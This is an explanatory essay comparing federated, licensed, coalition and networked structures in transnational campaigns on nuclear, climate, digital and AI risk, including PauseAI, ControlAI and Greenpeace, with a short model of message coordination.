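# Federated and centralized structures in transnational movements on technology risk

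## The structures and organizations compared

A transnational technology-risk movement is a sustained effort by people and organizations in several countries to stop, slow or regulate a technology they consider dangerous. Such movements date from the nuclear age, when scientists and physicians on both sides of the Cold War campaigned against nuclear weapons, and local opponents of reactors formed national and then international ties. Climate campaigners later organized across borders over fossil fuels, as did digital-rights groups over surveillance and data collection. Since 2023, new groups have asked governments to halt or restrict frontier AI, the most capable AI systems under development.

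These campaigns all address dangers that cross borders, but laws, courts, voters and most donors are national. Each campaign therefore needs groups that know their own country's politics and ask their governments for roughly the same thing. Each campaign decides early, and often without much thought, how to divide power between the national groups and a central body.

### Movements and organizations

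*Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (McCarthy and Zald, 1977) gave sociology its standard distinction between a movement and an organization. It defines a social movement as a set of preferences for change within a population, and a social movement organization as a formal body that adopts those preferences as its goals and tries to achieve them. Campaigners use "movement" more loosely, for all the organizations and supporters on one side of an issue. In either sense, a movement has no bank account or board, and nobody can expel a member from it, whereas an organization is a single legal or governing unit that can hire staff, own a name and be sued.

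*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is about keeping humans in charge of AI. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, ControlAI and PauseAI. They have no common leadership or budget.

Some campaigners regard this variety as a strength. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, draw on the movement strategist Bill Moyer, who held that a lasting movement needs four roles: citizens, change agents who organize them, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels. They cast their own group, PauseAI, as a change agent and ControlAI as a reformer. Prakash and Gugerty, however, argue in *Advocacy organizations and collective action* that groups with the same goal also compete for money and media attention, while scholars who study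 whole campaigns tend to assume that shared ideals override each group's interests. They therefore study individual organizations. Because only an organization has a centre, central power also has to be studied at that level.

The groups in a federation are legally separate but share one public name, so it can be hard to say whether a member is a local group or an organization of its own. PauseAI US could defensibly be described as either. In November 2025 Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* listed it among PauseAI's most prominent local groups, and five months later Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) called it a separate organization.

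### Five structures

The most centralized structure is a single organization with branches, in which one leadership directs the work in every country from one budget. Among the AI groups, the closest example is ControlAI, which campaigns against the building of superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *About Us*, it operates in Britain as a company limited by guarantee and in the United States as a 501(c)(4), a non-profit form that allows unlimited lobbying. Andrea Miotti is chief executive of both entities. ControlAI's other national operations are small and belong to the same organization. One employee leads the Canadian work, according to *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026). ControlAI's entry in the German Bundestag's lobby register (2026) gives a Washington address and names Miotti as the only person who lobbies directly. A federation requires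 separate leadership, so ControlAI's separate registrations do not make it one.

In a federation held together by a brand licence, separately run national groups use a common name with the owner's permission, which the owner can withdraw if a group breaks the conditions. Greenpeace International's *How we're structured* describes 25 independent national and regional organizations, active in more than 50 countries, and a coordinating body. The Dutch foundation behind that body, Stichting Greenpeace Council, licenses the others to use the name, as Greenpeace explains to its Australian supporters. The arrangement resembles a restaurant chain. Davis, McAdam and colleagues, in *Social Movements and Organization Theory*, point to John McCarthy's use of "franchising", a concept from research on firms such as McDonald's, to explain how movements reproduce their chapters.

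In a federation governed by its members' votes, the affiliates together are the highest authority and the central body works for them. Oxfam, the anti-poverty group, is a well-documented example from outside technology risk. *Increasing Effectiveness in Global NGO Networks* (Kramer, 2009) described how the chief executives of 14 national Oxfams led it jointly with one vote each, and every new affiliate added a seat. Friends of the Earth International works similarly, through a general meeting of its national groups.

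Coalitions require less of their members, which are independent organizations that keep their own names, budgets and other causes. The members campaign together for one demand, usually with a small secretariat to coordinate them. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) is the best-known example. A recent one is the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has its own chief executive and executive director and more than 50 member organizations on four continents.

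The last structure is a network with no legal centre. Groups adopt a shared name and method, and coordinate through calls and chat channels without any international body that could employ staff or give orders. Fridays for Future, the school-strike movement, grew this way. However, Greta Thunberg, who began the strikes, applied in 2020 to register the movement's name as a trademark, chiefly to stop commercial misuse.

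| Structure | Example | Who owns the name | Who holds the money | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single organization with branches | ControlAI | The organization | The organization, under one leadership | The central leadership |
| Federation under a brand licence | Greenpeace | The central foundation, which licenses it | Each national organization; the central body has its own budget | The international board, which trustees appointed by national organizations elect |
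| Federation governed by members' votes | Friends of the Earth International | Member groups share it, many alongside an older name of their own | Each national group, which pays a fee to the centre | The general meeting of member groups |
| Coalition with a small secretariat | ICAN | Partners keep their own names; the campaign has one too | Each partner; the secretariat raises its own budget | Each partner over itself; a steering group over the campaign |
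| Network with no legal centre | Fridays for Future | The founder sought a trademark; groups use the name freely | Each national or local group | Each group |

The rows are points on a spectrum, and the former Oxfam International director Doris Basler also takes this view in *Potential and peril when NGOs aspire to use a network structure*. Greenpeace combines two of the forms because, under its *Rules of Procedure* (2022), its licensed organizations choose the trustees who elect the board. It belongs with the brand licences because an affiliate that loses the licence is no longer part of Greenpeace, regardless of how it voted. Pugwash (2026), the association of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, has a central council and treasurer, but its groups in more than thirty countries and regions operate independently. PauseAI is harder still to place. PauseAI (2026) calls itself a federation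 in its charter, but its national groups typically have their own legal entities, and it tells them they should raise money for their own activities.

The order is also based only on formal power. A coalition secretariat that raises most of a campaign's money may have more influence over its partners than an elected federation board has over a rich affiliate.

### The organizations

The first nuclear case is International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of national medical groups that American and Soviet doctors founded in 1980. In 2007 it launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work towards a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Greenpeace started with a 1971 voyage from Canada to protest an American nuclear test, and now campaigns on many issues, including climate and oceans. Friends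 of the Earth International, also founded in 1971, links about seventy national environmental groups, many of which have long opposed nuclear power.

Climate Action Network, a coalition formed in 1989, coordinates environmental organizations at the United Nations climate talks. The American writer Bill McKibben and a group of students started 350.org in 2008; it has a central staff and works with many local groups that it does not control. Extinction Rebellion, which began in Britain in 2018, uses mass civil disobedience and lets any group that accepts its ten principles act in its name. Fridays for Future began the same year with Greta Thunberg's strike outside the Swedish parliament. European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital-rights organizations with an office in Brussels, works mainly on European Union law.

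The AI groups are much younger. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 to seek a pause in the development of the most powerful systems. By 2026, according to da Rui and Fournes, it had an organized presence in more than 15 countries and had spent under $600,000 in all. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, makes the same core demand through protests and grassroots lobbying. PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US in 2026. ControlAI also dates from 2023 and grew out of the AI company Conjecture. According to Transformer, it holds no demonstrations and concentrates on advertising and briefing politicians.

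### Four outcomes

This field has no agreed measure of which structure is most effective. Prakash and Gugerty observe that advocacy groups lack a common metric of performance and do not face the takeovers that discipline badly run firms. A 2019 study by Long Tran, which Bruno-van Vijfeijken summarizes, used interviews with 152 leaders of international non-governmental organizations (NGOs) registered in the United States. Leaders of centralized organizations rated their own effectiveness higher than leaders of decentralized ones did, but when asked about their peers, leaders saw more legitimacy in the decentralized organizations. The study measured leaders' beliefs, which may have little to do with what their organizations achieve.

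Four narrower outcomes are easier to trace. Message discipline is how consistently all parts of a movement state the same demand and avoid undercutting it. In a hypothetical case from Kramer, national leaders of one network publicly take opposite sides on a new treaty that would let countries claim carbon offsets for protecting forests. Resource allocation concerns who raises money and where it goes. Kramer's example is an American foundation that receives separate requests from two bodies with the same brand and wonders whether they are feuding. Legal risk covers the chance that a lawsuit or a hostile government disables the organization, and how far the damage spreads from one country's group to the rest. Policy wins are the laws, treaties and official decisions that a campaign helped bring about.

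These outcomes can conflict. A central body that tightly controls every statement may achieve a consistent message, but it may also find it harder to argue in court that a national group acted on its own.

### Why comparisons are weak evidence

The people, laws and events that give an organization its structure also affect how well it does, so a difference in results between a federation and a centralized organization may have nothing to do with structure. This selection problem affects almost every case above.

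Founders influence an organization's structure. Kramer, drawing on consulting work and interviews at more than 30 global NGOs, found that some organizations opened branches abroad from a strong centre, as The Nature Conservancy did. Most, including Oxfam and Doctors Without Borders, spread when like-minded people in another country started their own version, and the coordinating office was sometimes an afterthought. In those cases, the structure reflects how the group grew, which depended on who had the energy and the money. Activists also choose groups that suit their temperament. Transformer reports PauseAI's account that the founders of the protest group Stop AI set it up in 2024 because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. If Stop AI now has more arrests than PauseAI, the difference is better explained by who joined than by how the groups are organized.

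National law also affects how these organizations are governed, how they raise money and which tactics they use. A Dutch foundation has no members, so its board holds the power unless its rules give others a vote, as Greenpeace's do. PauseAI's *Legal Information* shows that the group is the same type of foundation, with an unpaid board of three that manages the money. In the United States, PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3), which can offer donors a tax deduction but may lobby only within limits. ControlAI's American arm is a 501(c)(4), which gives up the deduction and may lobby freely.

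The organizations also worked in different periods. Fridays for Future and Extinction Rebellion could do without a strong international office partly because by 2018 activists could coordinate across borders on their phones, which IPPNW's doctors could not do in 1980. A single event can also help every group in a movement at once. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, Fournes described an explosion of interest in AI safety within a week. Any success an AI group reports for that autumn is therefore partly due to the resignation.

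Several of these problems affect comparisons of lobbying figures. PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers. ControlAI's one employee in Canada reports more than 200 briefings, to over 135 lawmakers, since July 2025. These figures are not enough to show that centralized organizations get more out of each person, because the two groups work in different legislatures and under different tax rules, and a "meeting" may not be equivalent to a briefing of at least half an hour. Funding also differs. Fournes puts ControlAI's operating budget at about ten times that of PauseAI, the international body. The figures are also self-reported, as is much of the record on AI campaigning. In the survey of grassroots groups in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), most of the groups wrote their own entries.

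Studies of older organizations have a different weakness, because they tend to start from the successful ones. Kramer recommends a hybrid in which the centre sets common goals and affiliates divide the leading roles among themselves, and cites four organizations that had moved towards it, all with ten years or more of impressive growth. Kramer does not include organizations that tried the same hybrid and shrank, so the growth cannot be credited to the hybrid. Policy wins are just as hard to attribute. Kramer links Oxfam's decision to speak with one voice in a 1998 campaign on poor countries' debt to the broader debt relief that creditors agreed in 1999. Jubilee 2000, a much looser coalition with campaigns in dozens of countries, was pressing the same creditors at the same time, so the debt relief can be cited as evidence for both a tighter federation and a loose coalition.

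Poor performance can also lead an organization to centralize. Half a dozen Oxfam affiliates arrived separately after the 1976 Guatemala earthquake, and Kramer presents Oxfam's later move to a tighter structure as a response to that sort of duplication. An organization that centralizes after a failure may look worse than its decentralized peers for years, even though the new structure didn't cause the problems.

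Case histories can show how a structure produces a result, for example by recording who refused to sign a statement, which entity a court could reach, or whose money paid for the lobbyist. They are most convincing when an organization changes its rules but keeps the same leaders, country and cause, or when several affiliates face the same shock under different rules. Such cases are few, and they cannot establish how often a federation would outperform a centralized organization.

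## Who decides, and how an affiliate leaves

### Three powers

Most international campaigns are centralized in some respects and not in others, so asking whether one is centralized rarely gets a useful answer. In *Internal Affairs* (2012), a study of human-rights organizations, the political scientist Wendy Wong divides control of an agenda into three parts, which Quarter's *Book Review* lists as developing proposals, enforcing them and implementing them.

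Proposal power is the ability to put an issue, a position or a campaign before the organization. Enforcement power is the ability to make everyone keep to the agenda, including by stopping a member group that works against it. Implementation power is the ability to choose tactics and timing. In an anti-nuclear federation, for example, a central office might draft the demand for a halt to new reactors, and an international board might stop a national group from asking for safer ones instead. The national group could still choose between a lawsuit and a march.

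Wong argues that organizations have most influence on international human rights norms, such as the norm that no government may torture, when the centre proposes and enforces the agenda and local groups implement it. According to Quarter, this goes against the prevailing view because it treats structure, rather than the amount of resources, as the deciding factor. Wong's book compares Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch with several other organizations, including Oxfam International, Anti-Slavery International and the International League of Human Rights, according to the publisher's summary in 49th Shelf's *Political Science Human Rights*.

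Amnesty is the model case. For decades, researchers at its London secretariat chose which prisoners Amnesty would try to free, and the secretariat assigned them to local groups in other countries. Local groups could not choose which prisoners to adopt, and Amnesty's rules largely kept members from working on abuses in their own country. Within those limits, members decided how to raise money, whom to lobby and how to get into the local paper. Amnesty began its campaign against torture in 1972, twelve years before the United Nations adopted a convention against it. openDemocracy's *Time for change*, an essay that applies Wong's argument to later campaigns, describes Amnesty as the information and advocacy centre of the anti-torture effort.

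The essay's other example is the Control Arms coalition. Work towards an Arms Trade Treaty, a set of international rules on weapons exports, suffered for years from the lack of a cohesive agenda, until Control Arms gave campaigners clear focal points and shared tactics. Oxfam and Amnesty helped found the coalition but remained independent. A coalition can therefore meet Wong's conditions without becoming a single organization, provided its members let a small group write the demand and then keep to it.

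A handful of organizations from one field is weak evidence for a general rule. Amnesty started in 1961, before most of its rivals, and its early fame may explain its influence as well as its structure does. Human Rights Watch also fits the rule poorly, because it is a single organization run from New York whose own staff do most of the work, yet it is hardly less influential on human rights than Oxfam. Central control of the agenda may matter much more than local control of tactics. *Internal, Interactive, and Institutional Factors* (Heiss and Johnson, 2016) reviews Wong's book together with two others and treats internal structure as one of several influences on an organization, alongside its dealings with other actors and the institutions around it.

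The three powers are still useful for reading an organization's rules. Enforcement is the hardest to establish, because the centre needs something it can withhold from an affiliate that refuses to cooperate.

### The fight over the Greenpeace name

In Greenpeace that is the name, which the central body owns because two of the early groups fought over it in court.

By the late 1970s, groups in North America, Europe and the Pacific called themselves Greenpeace. The original group, in Vancouver, considered itself the headquarters, but the others had never agreed to that. Vancouver was deep in debt after years of expensive expeditions, while the San Francisco group was raising more money than Vancouver was. Vancouver wanted authority over the American groups' fundraising and direction, and San Francisco refused. In 1979 the Vancouver group sued the San Francisco group over the use of the name.

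David McTaggart, a Canadian who had built up the European groups, brokered a settlement. Vancouver dropped the suit and its claim to lead the others, and the European groups paid Vancouver's debts. A new international organization would hold the name and set the overall direction. Each office would have one vote and pay the organization a percentage of its income. The groups reached this agreement on 14 October 1979. *Statutenwijziging Stichting Greenpeace Council* (2022), the Dutch deed that amended Greenpeace International's articles, dates the founding of the legal entity to 19 November 1979.

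The settlement gave the Greenpeace name to a body that no national group owned, which made it tolerable to groups that would never have accepted orders from Vancouver. Both sides in the dispute kept their supporters and offices. London Greenpeace, a small, separate group that had used the name since the early 1970s, stayed outside the new organization and kept using the name for decades.

Friends of the Earth had no such fight. David Brower founded the American group in 1969 after leaving the Sierra Club, an older conservation society, in a conflict over its goals and tactics. He wanted the new organization to be international and decentralized. Groups from the United States, France, Sweden and Britain set up the international federation in 1971 to link them as equals, and it has never had a central owner in the way Greenpeace has.

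### Joining

Few campaigning organizations publish rules as detailed as Greenpeace's. Greenpeace International's *Stichting Greenpeace Council Rules of Procedure* (2022) governed the network until a reform took effect on 1 January 2026. The reform changed who appoints the international board and what the affiliates may decide, but the 2022 rules remain the fullest account of how a national group joins and what it must then do.

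Greenpeace International's *Stichting Greenpeace Council Articles of Association* (2019) require the international board to approve a new national organization unanimously. The 2022 rules also required a two-thirds vote in the Council, the assembly to which each affiliate sends one representative, called a trustee. The organization then entered as a candidate. It had to exist legally in its own country, adopt articles consistent with the international ones and sign a licence agreement for the name. The International Executive Director, who manages the central body, checked the application, and the board ratified the result. A rejected group could not appeal but could apply again after six months.

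A candidate's trustee could speak in the Council and sit on its committees but could not vote. To earn a vote, the affiliate had to meet a second and more demanding set of conditions:

- It had to send the central body monthly financial reports and audited annual accounts.
- It had to have at least the beginnings of a public supporter base, or a likelihood of building one.
- It had to devote at least 80% of its campaign resources to projects that contributed to the common global programme.
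- Its choice of executive director needed the agreement of the International Executive Director, who could disqualify candidates. Only the national board could dismiss a director, normally after consulting the centre.

These conditions give the centre influence long before any dispute arises. A national director who owes the job partly to the Amsterdam office, and sends it monthly accounts, is unlikely to act in a way the office does not expect.

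Friends of the Earth International mostly admits existing groups. According to an older description by the federation, roughly half of its members call themselves "Friends of the Earth" in their own language. The rest use other names, such as BUND in Germany and Milieudefensie in the Netherlands, which each have their own members, donors and reputation at home. Such a group gains allies and an international voice by joining, but it does not depend on the federation for its public identity.

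### Voting

Both federations give votes equal weight. In the Greenpeace Council, each voting organization had one vote, whatever its size or income. In Friends of the Earth International, all members have an equal say at a week-long general meeting every two years. A member of its executive committee compared the event to a mini United Nations in Friends of the Earth's *Biannual General Meeting* (2008).

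The two assemblies nevertheless give affiliates very different amounts of power. A Greenpeace trustee may consult their national board but may not take binding instructions from it, and is supposed to act for the whole network. Under the 2022 rules, national staff could not be trustees, and nobody could sit on a national board and the international board at the same time. In Friends of the Earth International, by contrast, the affiliates supply the leadership. The general meeting directly elects a chairperson, who sits on the executive committee with a representative of the group that will host the next meeting and representatives of up to seven member groups.

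Under Greenpeace's 2022 rules, ordinary business needed a simple majority of the trustees present. A new ceiling on the central budget needed two-thirds of all voting trustees, and a change to the articles needed four-fifths of the trustees present. If all 25 affiliates had a vote and attended, nine could block a new budget ceiling and six could block a change to the articles.

The board had its own veto, since Council decisions came into force only once the board had ratified them, except for decisions to elect or remove board members. A board that refused had to call an extraordinary meeting and justify itself, and the Council could dismiss board members by a two-thirds vote. Each body could therefore block the other, but only the Council could replace the other's members. The board's control over voting rights weakened that advantage. At the start of every Council meeting, it announced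 which affiliates were entitled to vote, including in elections to the board, and its decision was final.

The 2026 reform moved power further towards the centre. Greenpeace International's *How we're governed* describes a Management Board, whose only member is the International Executive Director, overseen by a Supervisory Board of five to nine people. Trustees used to elect the board, but the Supervisory Board now appoints its own members, following the binding nominations of a search committee that includes trustees chosen by the Council. The Council used to approve changes to the model licence, the central budget ceiling and the formula for affiliates' contributions, but the Supervisory Board now consults it instead.

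The affiliates can still remove the Supervisory Board through the Council, but they have lost several of the smaller powers that made such a drastic step unnecessary. If the Council dislikes a new licence, it has few options between objecting to it and dismissing the people responsible.

Greenpeace International's *Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) reports that a committee of Council and board members prepared the reform and that the 2025 general meeting agreed to it. Under the rules then in force, changing the articles required the approval of four-fifths of the trustees present. The reform is a rare case of an organization changing its rules while its leaders and cause stay the same, but after less than a year there are no results to compare.

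### Adopting a policy

In Friends of the Earth International, the general meeting decides the federation's policies and activities, so a small group from a poor country can propose a campaign and vote on it with the same weight as the largest European group. The executive committee and the international programme coordinators, whose positions the meeting confirms, work within the members' decisions.

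Greenpeace's process starts nearer the centre, with the International Executive Director. Under the 2022 rules, the director drafted recommendations after consulting the national directors, who met once a year, and a smaller team of up to seven of them, which met monthly. Neither group voted. The director looked for broad agreement and could go ahead without it, but then had to explain why. The international board then approved the long-term framework, including any new campaign area. The Council could discuss strategic questions and make non-binding recommendations to the board.

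Greenpeace International calls its operating model "tight-loose-tight". The centre closely coordinates high-level strategy, the national organizations develop and run their own campaign projects, and the centre closely evaluates the results. The staffing matches this description. The central body had the equivalent of 464 full-time employees in 2025, not counting an Indian fundraising subsidiary, while Greenpeace International (2026) gives a total of 3,580 staff across the network. More than half of the central employees worked inside national offices, where they could see what the affiliates were doing and help them do it.

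Greenpeace therefore comes close to the structure Wong recommends. The centre does most of the proposing and nearly all of the enforcing, and the affiliates choose how to campaign. The articles also require affiliates' policy declarations to agree with those of the international foundation, so an affiliate that campaigned for new nuclear power stations, for instance, would breach them.

### The licence and expulsion

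An affiliate in breach may first lose its vote. Under the 2022 rules, the International Executive Director regularly reviewed whether each organization still met the conditions for voting. If one did not, the director recommended withdrawing its vote, and the board decided. The affiliate kept its licence in the meantime, so it could continue its campaigns while suspended from the assembly.

Expulsion requires four-fifths of the votes cast at a board meeting where every member is present or represented. On a board of five to nine members who all vote, two votes against are enough to block it. The board may also withdraw the right to use the name through the procedure in the licence agreement. The 2019 articles bar any amendment to the clauses on admission, expulsion and control of the name. The 2022 articles repeat the expulsion clause, and the 2026 reform presumably left it in place.

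An expelled affiliate would still exist under its own country's law, with its own board, staff and bank accounts, but it would lose the name under which its donors had signed up. The 2019 articles also give the international board the power to "control and protect" the funds of its sections. A Dutch foundation might struggle to enforce that power against an unwilling organization in a foreign court, and would find it much easier to take away the name.

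The centre can also hold a reserve power inside an affiliate. The current bylaws of Greenpeace Nordic (2026) limit the association to 20 voting members, none of whom may be staff or board members. If fewer than six remain, either the affiliate's own board or the international foundation in Amsterdam may appoint new ones. The foundation could therefore choose the replacements if most of the voting members walked out. The many thousands of people who donate to Greenpeace in the Nordic countries have no vote on these appointments.

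Greenpeace International maintains that it "does not exercise control" over the national organizations. This describes daily campaigning fairly, since they choose and run their own projects, but it describes Greenpeace International's reserve powers less well. Those powers rarely need to be used because every national director knows that permission to use the Greenpeace name can be withdrawn.

Friends of the Earth International has less control over its members. The general meeting decides what the federation does, so a group's peers ultimately decide whether to remove it, and a group with its own established name can leave without much disruption. Ecuador's Acción Ecológica left in 2002 in a dispute over the influence of northern groups. It kept its name, members and funds and continued to campaign, while the federation lost a well-known group from the global South.

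### Two breakaways where nobody controlled the name

Pirate Parties International is an example of a federation whose members lose almost nothing by leaving. The first Pirate Party appeared in Sweden in 2006 and campaigned for copyright reform and online privacy. Activists in other countries copied its programme and name, and in 2010 some of these parties founded Pirate Parties International in Brussels. The federation could admit members and hold assemblies, but it had not created the parties and did not own their name.

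Around 2015 several national parties, including the British, Australian and Icelandic ones, left Pirate Parties International. They thought it was badly run and did too little to justify the time and money they put into it. Disagreements over copyright or privacy played little part. European parties also had an alternative by then, the separate European Pirate Party they had founded in 2014.

Each party that left kept its name, its members and its money. The international association continued with fewer members and a weaker claim to speak for the movement. Leaving did the Icelandic party no visible harm at home, where it won ten of the 63 seats in parliament in 2016. Icelandic voters had no reason to care whether the party belonged to an association in Brussels, so the association could persuade it to stay only by being useful to it.

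The dispute in Extinction Rebellion was about the movement's demands. The British founders demanded that governments tell the truth about the climate, cut emissions to net zero by 2025 and create a citizens' assembly. Extinction Rebellion US added a fourth demand, for a just transition that put vulnerable people and Indigenous sovereignty first and included reparations for environmental injustice. Some American activists objected that this would narrow the movement's appeal and distract it from the climate. In 2020 they founded a rival organization, XR America, without the fourth demand. Their opponents replied that a climate movement that set racial justice aside would repeat an old failing of American environmentalism.

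For a time, two national organizations with different demands used the Extinction Rebellion name in the United States. Both could say that they accepted the movement's ten principles, the only condition for using the name. Neither could withhold the logo, an hourglass in a circle, from the other, because a London artist had designed it years before Extinction Rebellion existed and allowed anyone to use it for non-commercial purposes. Most local groups appear to have stayed with Extinction Rebellion US, which also kept whatever funds it had raised, and XR America had to find its own supporters and donors.

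No international board could decide which of the two groups was the real one. The older group could only disown its rival publicly, much as PauseAI later did when it withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US. A public disavowal lets journalists and donors know that two groups have split, but the disowned group keeps the name unless somebody has the legal right to take it back.

The Pirate parties left an organization they found useless, and a stronger centre might have annoyed them even more. In Extinction Rebellion, by contrast, a central body that licensed the movement's name could have forced one side to campaign under a different one. But it would first have had to decide whether the fourth demand was compatible with the movement's principles, and that decision might well have caused another split.

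### Where Young and Wong conflict

Twenty years before Wong's book, Dennis Young, an American scholar of non-profit organizations, argued in the journal *Voluntas* that decentralized and federated structures seem more viable for international advocacy. Young reasoned that associations working across borders face formidable organizational problems, even with cheaper travel and better communications, and that the successful ones choose a structure that accommodates those problems. Young presented this as a hypothesis and examined it in a preliminary way through case studies of three associations.

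Much of the disagreement between Young, who seems to prefer decentralization, and Wong, who seems to prefer central control, comes from addressing different questions. Young is concerned with the form of the whole association, and Wong with who holds particular powers inside it. Amnesty, Wong's model case, is a federation whose national sections send delegates to an international assembly. Greenpeace fits both views because its separate national organizations run their own campaigns under an agenda the centre largely writes and enforces.

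Young and Wong also measure different things. Young asks whether an association is viable, and Wong asks whether it changes international norms. An organization can last for fifty years without changing many norms, or win a treaty and then collapse, so evidence for one claim may be irrelevant to the other.

Young's and Wong's reasoning conflict over what should happen when an affiliate rejects a policy that the federation has adopted. Suppose that a climate federation decides to oppose all nuclear power, and its affiliate in a country that depends on reactors wants to stay silent. Young's reasoning favours letting it do so, because the affiliate knows its own voters and donors, and a federation that overrules such knowledge will lose members. On Wong's reasoning, the exception is dangerous because ministers elsewhere will notice it and the federation's position will carry less weight.

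The second point of conflict is whether affiliates should write the agenda as well as carry it out. Friends of the Earth International lets them do both, through its general meeting. Wong would therefore expect it to have less influence than Greenpeace, while Young's argument suggests that its members will stay because they feel the policies are their own.

The histories in this section give some support to each view. Friends of the Earth International grew from four national groups to more than seventy with a weak centre and equal votes, which fits Young's view of what makes an association viable. The early Greenpeace groups had even more freedom, and they ended up in court. Affiliates may resent a strong centre, but they also leave one that does nothing for them. Pirate Parties International, a loose federation, lost several of its best-known members within about five years, which also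 fits poorly with Young's view.

More recent research suggests that the lack of central authority is a problem for federations. *Governance for global integration* (Ebrahim, Brown and Batliwala, 2022) studied ten international advocacy organizations that had reformed their governance to act together more effectively. Their common difficulty was the centre's limited authority over the national units and its weak claim to own them. The reforms did not converge on one model, and the study distinguishes four structures for making global decisions more coherent, among them the federation, the looser confederation and the network. Because the study covered only organizations that wanted more integration, it cannot show how many others were content without it.

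How far a federation can follow Wong on enforcement depends largely on what an affiliate would lose by leaving. A Greenpeace affiliate that left would have to explain to its donors why it was no longer called Greenpeace, so the central body can insist on a common policy and expect most affiliates to comply. Milieudefensie, the Dutch member of Friends of the Earth International, has its own name and could leave with little disruption. If the federation tried to impose a policy on it in the same way, Milieudefensie would be more likely to leave than comply, as Young's argument implies.

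## Keeping a common message across countries

An affiliate can stay in a federation and still contradict its common policy in public. If one national group asks for a ban and another with the same name asks for better safety rules, ministers in both countries can reply that the movement has not decided what it wants. Central bodies have several ways to prevent this, but each one requires money, slows the movement down or reduces goodwill.

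### The tools and what they cost

Most campaigns start with an agreed demand, a sentence or short list that every group endorses. Agreeing on it takes little money but a lot of negotiation, and the most cautious group tends to set the wording. The demand is also slow to change. If it becomes outdated a month after Friends of the Earth International's general meeting, it may stay in place for almost two years, until the next meeting.

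A controlled symbol, such as a licensed name or logo, ties groups more closely to the shared demand. Its owner has to register it in each country, watch for misuse and sometimes pay lawyers. The licence has little influence over what supporters tell reporters, even if it fixes the wording on their badges.

Training material, such as fact sheets, speaking notes and prepared answers to hostile questions, helps keep the message common across countries. openDemocracy credits Amnesty's centralized research with making its information and advocacy consistent, and warns that decentralizing the work would weaken that strength. But the material needs constant translation and updating, and notes written in London may not persuade people in Jakarta.

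Many campaigns, including PauseAI, also route press requests to chosen spokespeople. This keeps inexperienced volunteers off live television, but it takes time, and a reporter with a one-hour deadline will call somebody else. Local organizers who are never allowed to speak get no practice with interviews.

Control of social media accounts matters more than it did when movements spoke mainly through newspapers, because a post reaches every country at once without passing through an editor. A federation can require two people to approve each post, or consult national groups before posting on a contested subject. If too many people can veto a post, the federation will not be able to comment on news while it is fresh.

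Sanctions come last, and range from privately requesting a correction to publicly disavowing an affiliate, suspending its vote and withdrawing its right to use the shared name. Disavowal needs no legal power, so even the loosest network can use it, but it draws attention to the disagreement. A federation that expels an affiliate loses that affiliate's staff, donors and local knowledge.

### How much agreement is worth having

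Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, modelled a company whose divisions must adapt to local conditions and coordinate with each other. A simplified version of their model fits a federation of two affiliates.

Suppose that a federation campaigns against coal. Its affiliate in a country without mines does best by demanding immediate closure, which is at +1 on a scale of possible messages. Its affiliate in a mining country does best by demanding slow closure with pay for the miners, at −1. If the messages they actually use are m1 and m2, the federation's total loss is

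(m1 − 1)² + (m2 + 1)² + d(m1 − m2)²

The first two terms measure how badly each message fits its own country. The third measures the harm done by contradiction, and d sets how much contradiction matters. d is small if nobody compares the two countries and large if both governments are negotiating the same treaty.

The best uniform message is 0, halfway between the two. This puts each affiliate one unit from what works at home, so the loss is 1 + 1 = 2, whatever the value of d. Under full independence, both messages fit perfectly but are two units apart, and the loss is 4d. The best compromise moves each message part of the way towards the middle, to 1/(1 + 2d) and −1/(1 + 2d), for a loss of 4d/(1 + 2d). At d = 0.5, uniformity and independence each give a loss of 2, while the compromise puts the messages at +0.5 and −0.5 and gives a loss of 1.

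The compromise scores best at every positive value of d, partly because of how the model is built. Small departures are barely penalized because the distances are squared, and the model assumes that a message can be anywhere on the scale. Some demands have no middle position. A climate federation can support nuclear power or oppose it, but half-supporting it would satisfy nobody. The choice is then between uniformity and independence, and independence is better only if d is below 0.5.

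The central body also depends on its affiliates to tell it which message works in each country, and they have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the centre believes them, and each affiliate cares about the fit in its own country and half the harm from contradiction. At d = 0.5, two honest affiliates lose 0.5 each. If the first claims its best message is +1.4, the centre will assign it +0.8 instead of +0.5. The first affiliate's loss then falls to 0.4, while the other's rises to 0.72.

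The other affiliate can do the same. When both exaggerate as much as is in their interest, they claim +1.5 and −1.5, the messages end up at +0.75 and −0.75, and the total loss is 1.25. Both would be better off if both were honest. The problem grows with d, because a centre that cares more about agreement moves their messages closer to the middle, and the affiliates exaggerate more to counter this. At d = 2, each claims to be three times as far from the middle as it really is.

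| Cost of contradiction (d) | Uniform message | Full independence | Best compromise | Compromise based on exaggerated reports | Affiliates choose, each counting half the cost of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.78 |

When d is above 1, a centre that trusts its affiliates does worse than one that ignores them and imposes the midpoint. Affiliates that choose their own messages do better than either, provided they know each other's circumstances and care somewhat about the contradiction.

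A shrewder centre would discount what its affiliates report. The affiliates would expect this, and their reports would carry only rough information, such as "we need something softer". *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008) models this kind of communication, in which nobody can check the reports and there is no penalty for exaggerating. It shows that a greater need for coordination improves communication between divisions but worsens communication with headquarters. Decentralization can therefore be the better choice even when coordination is extremely important.

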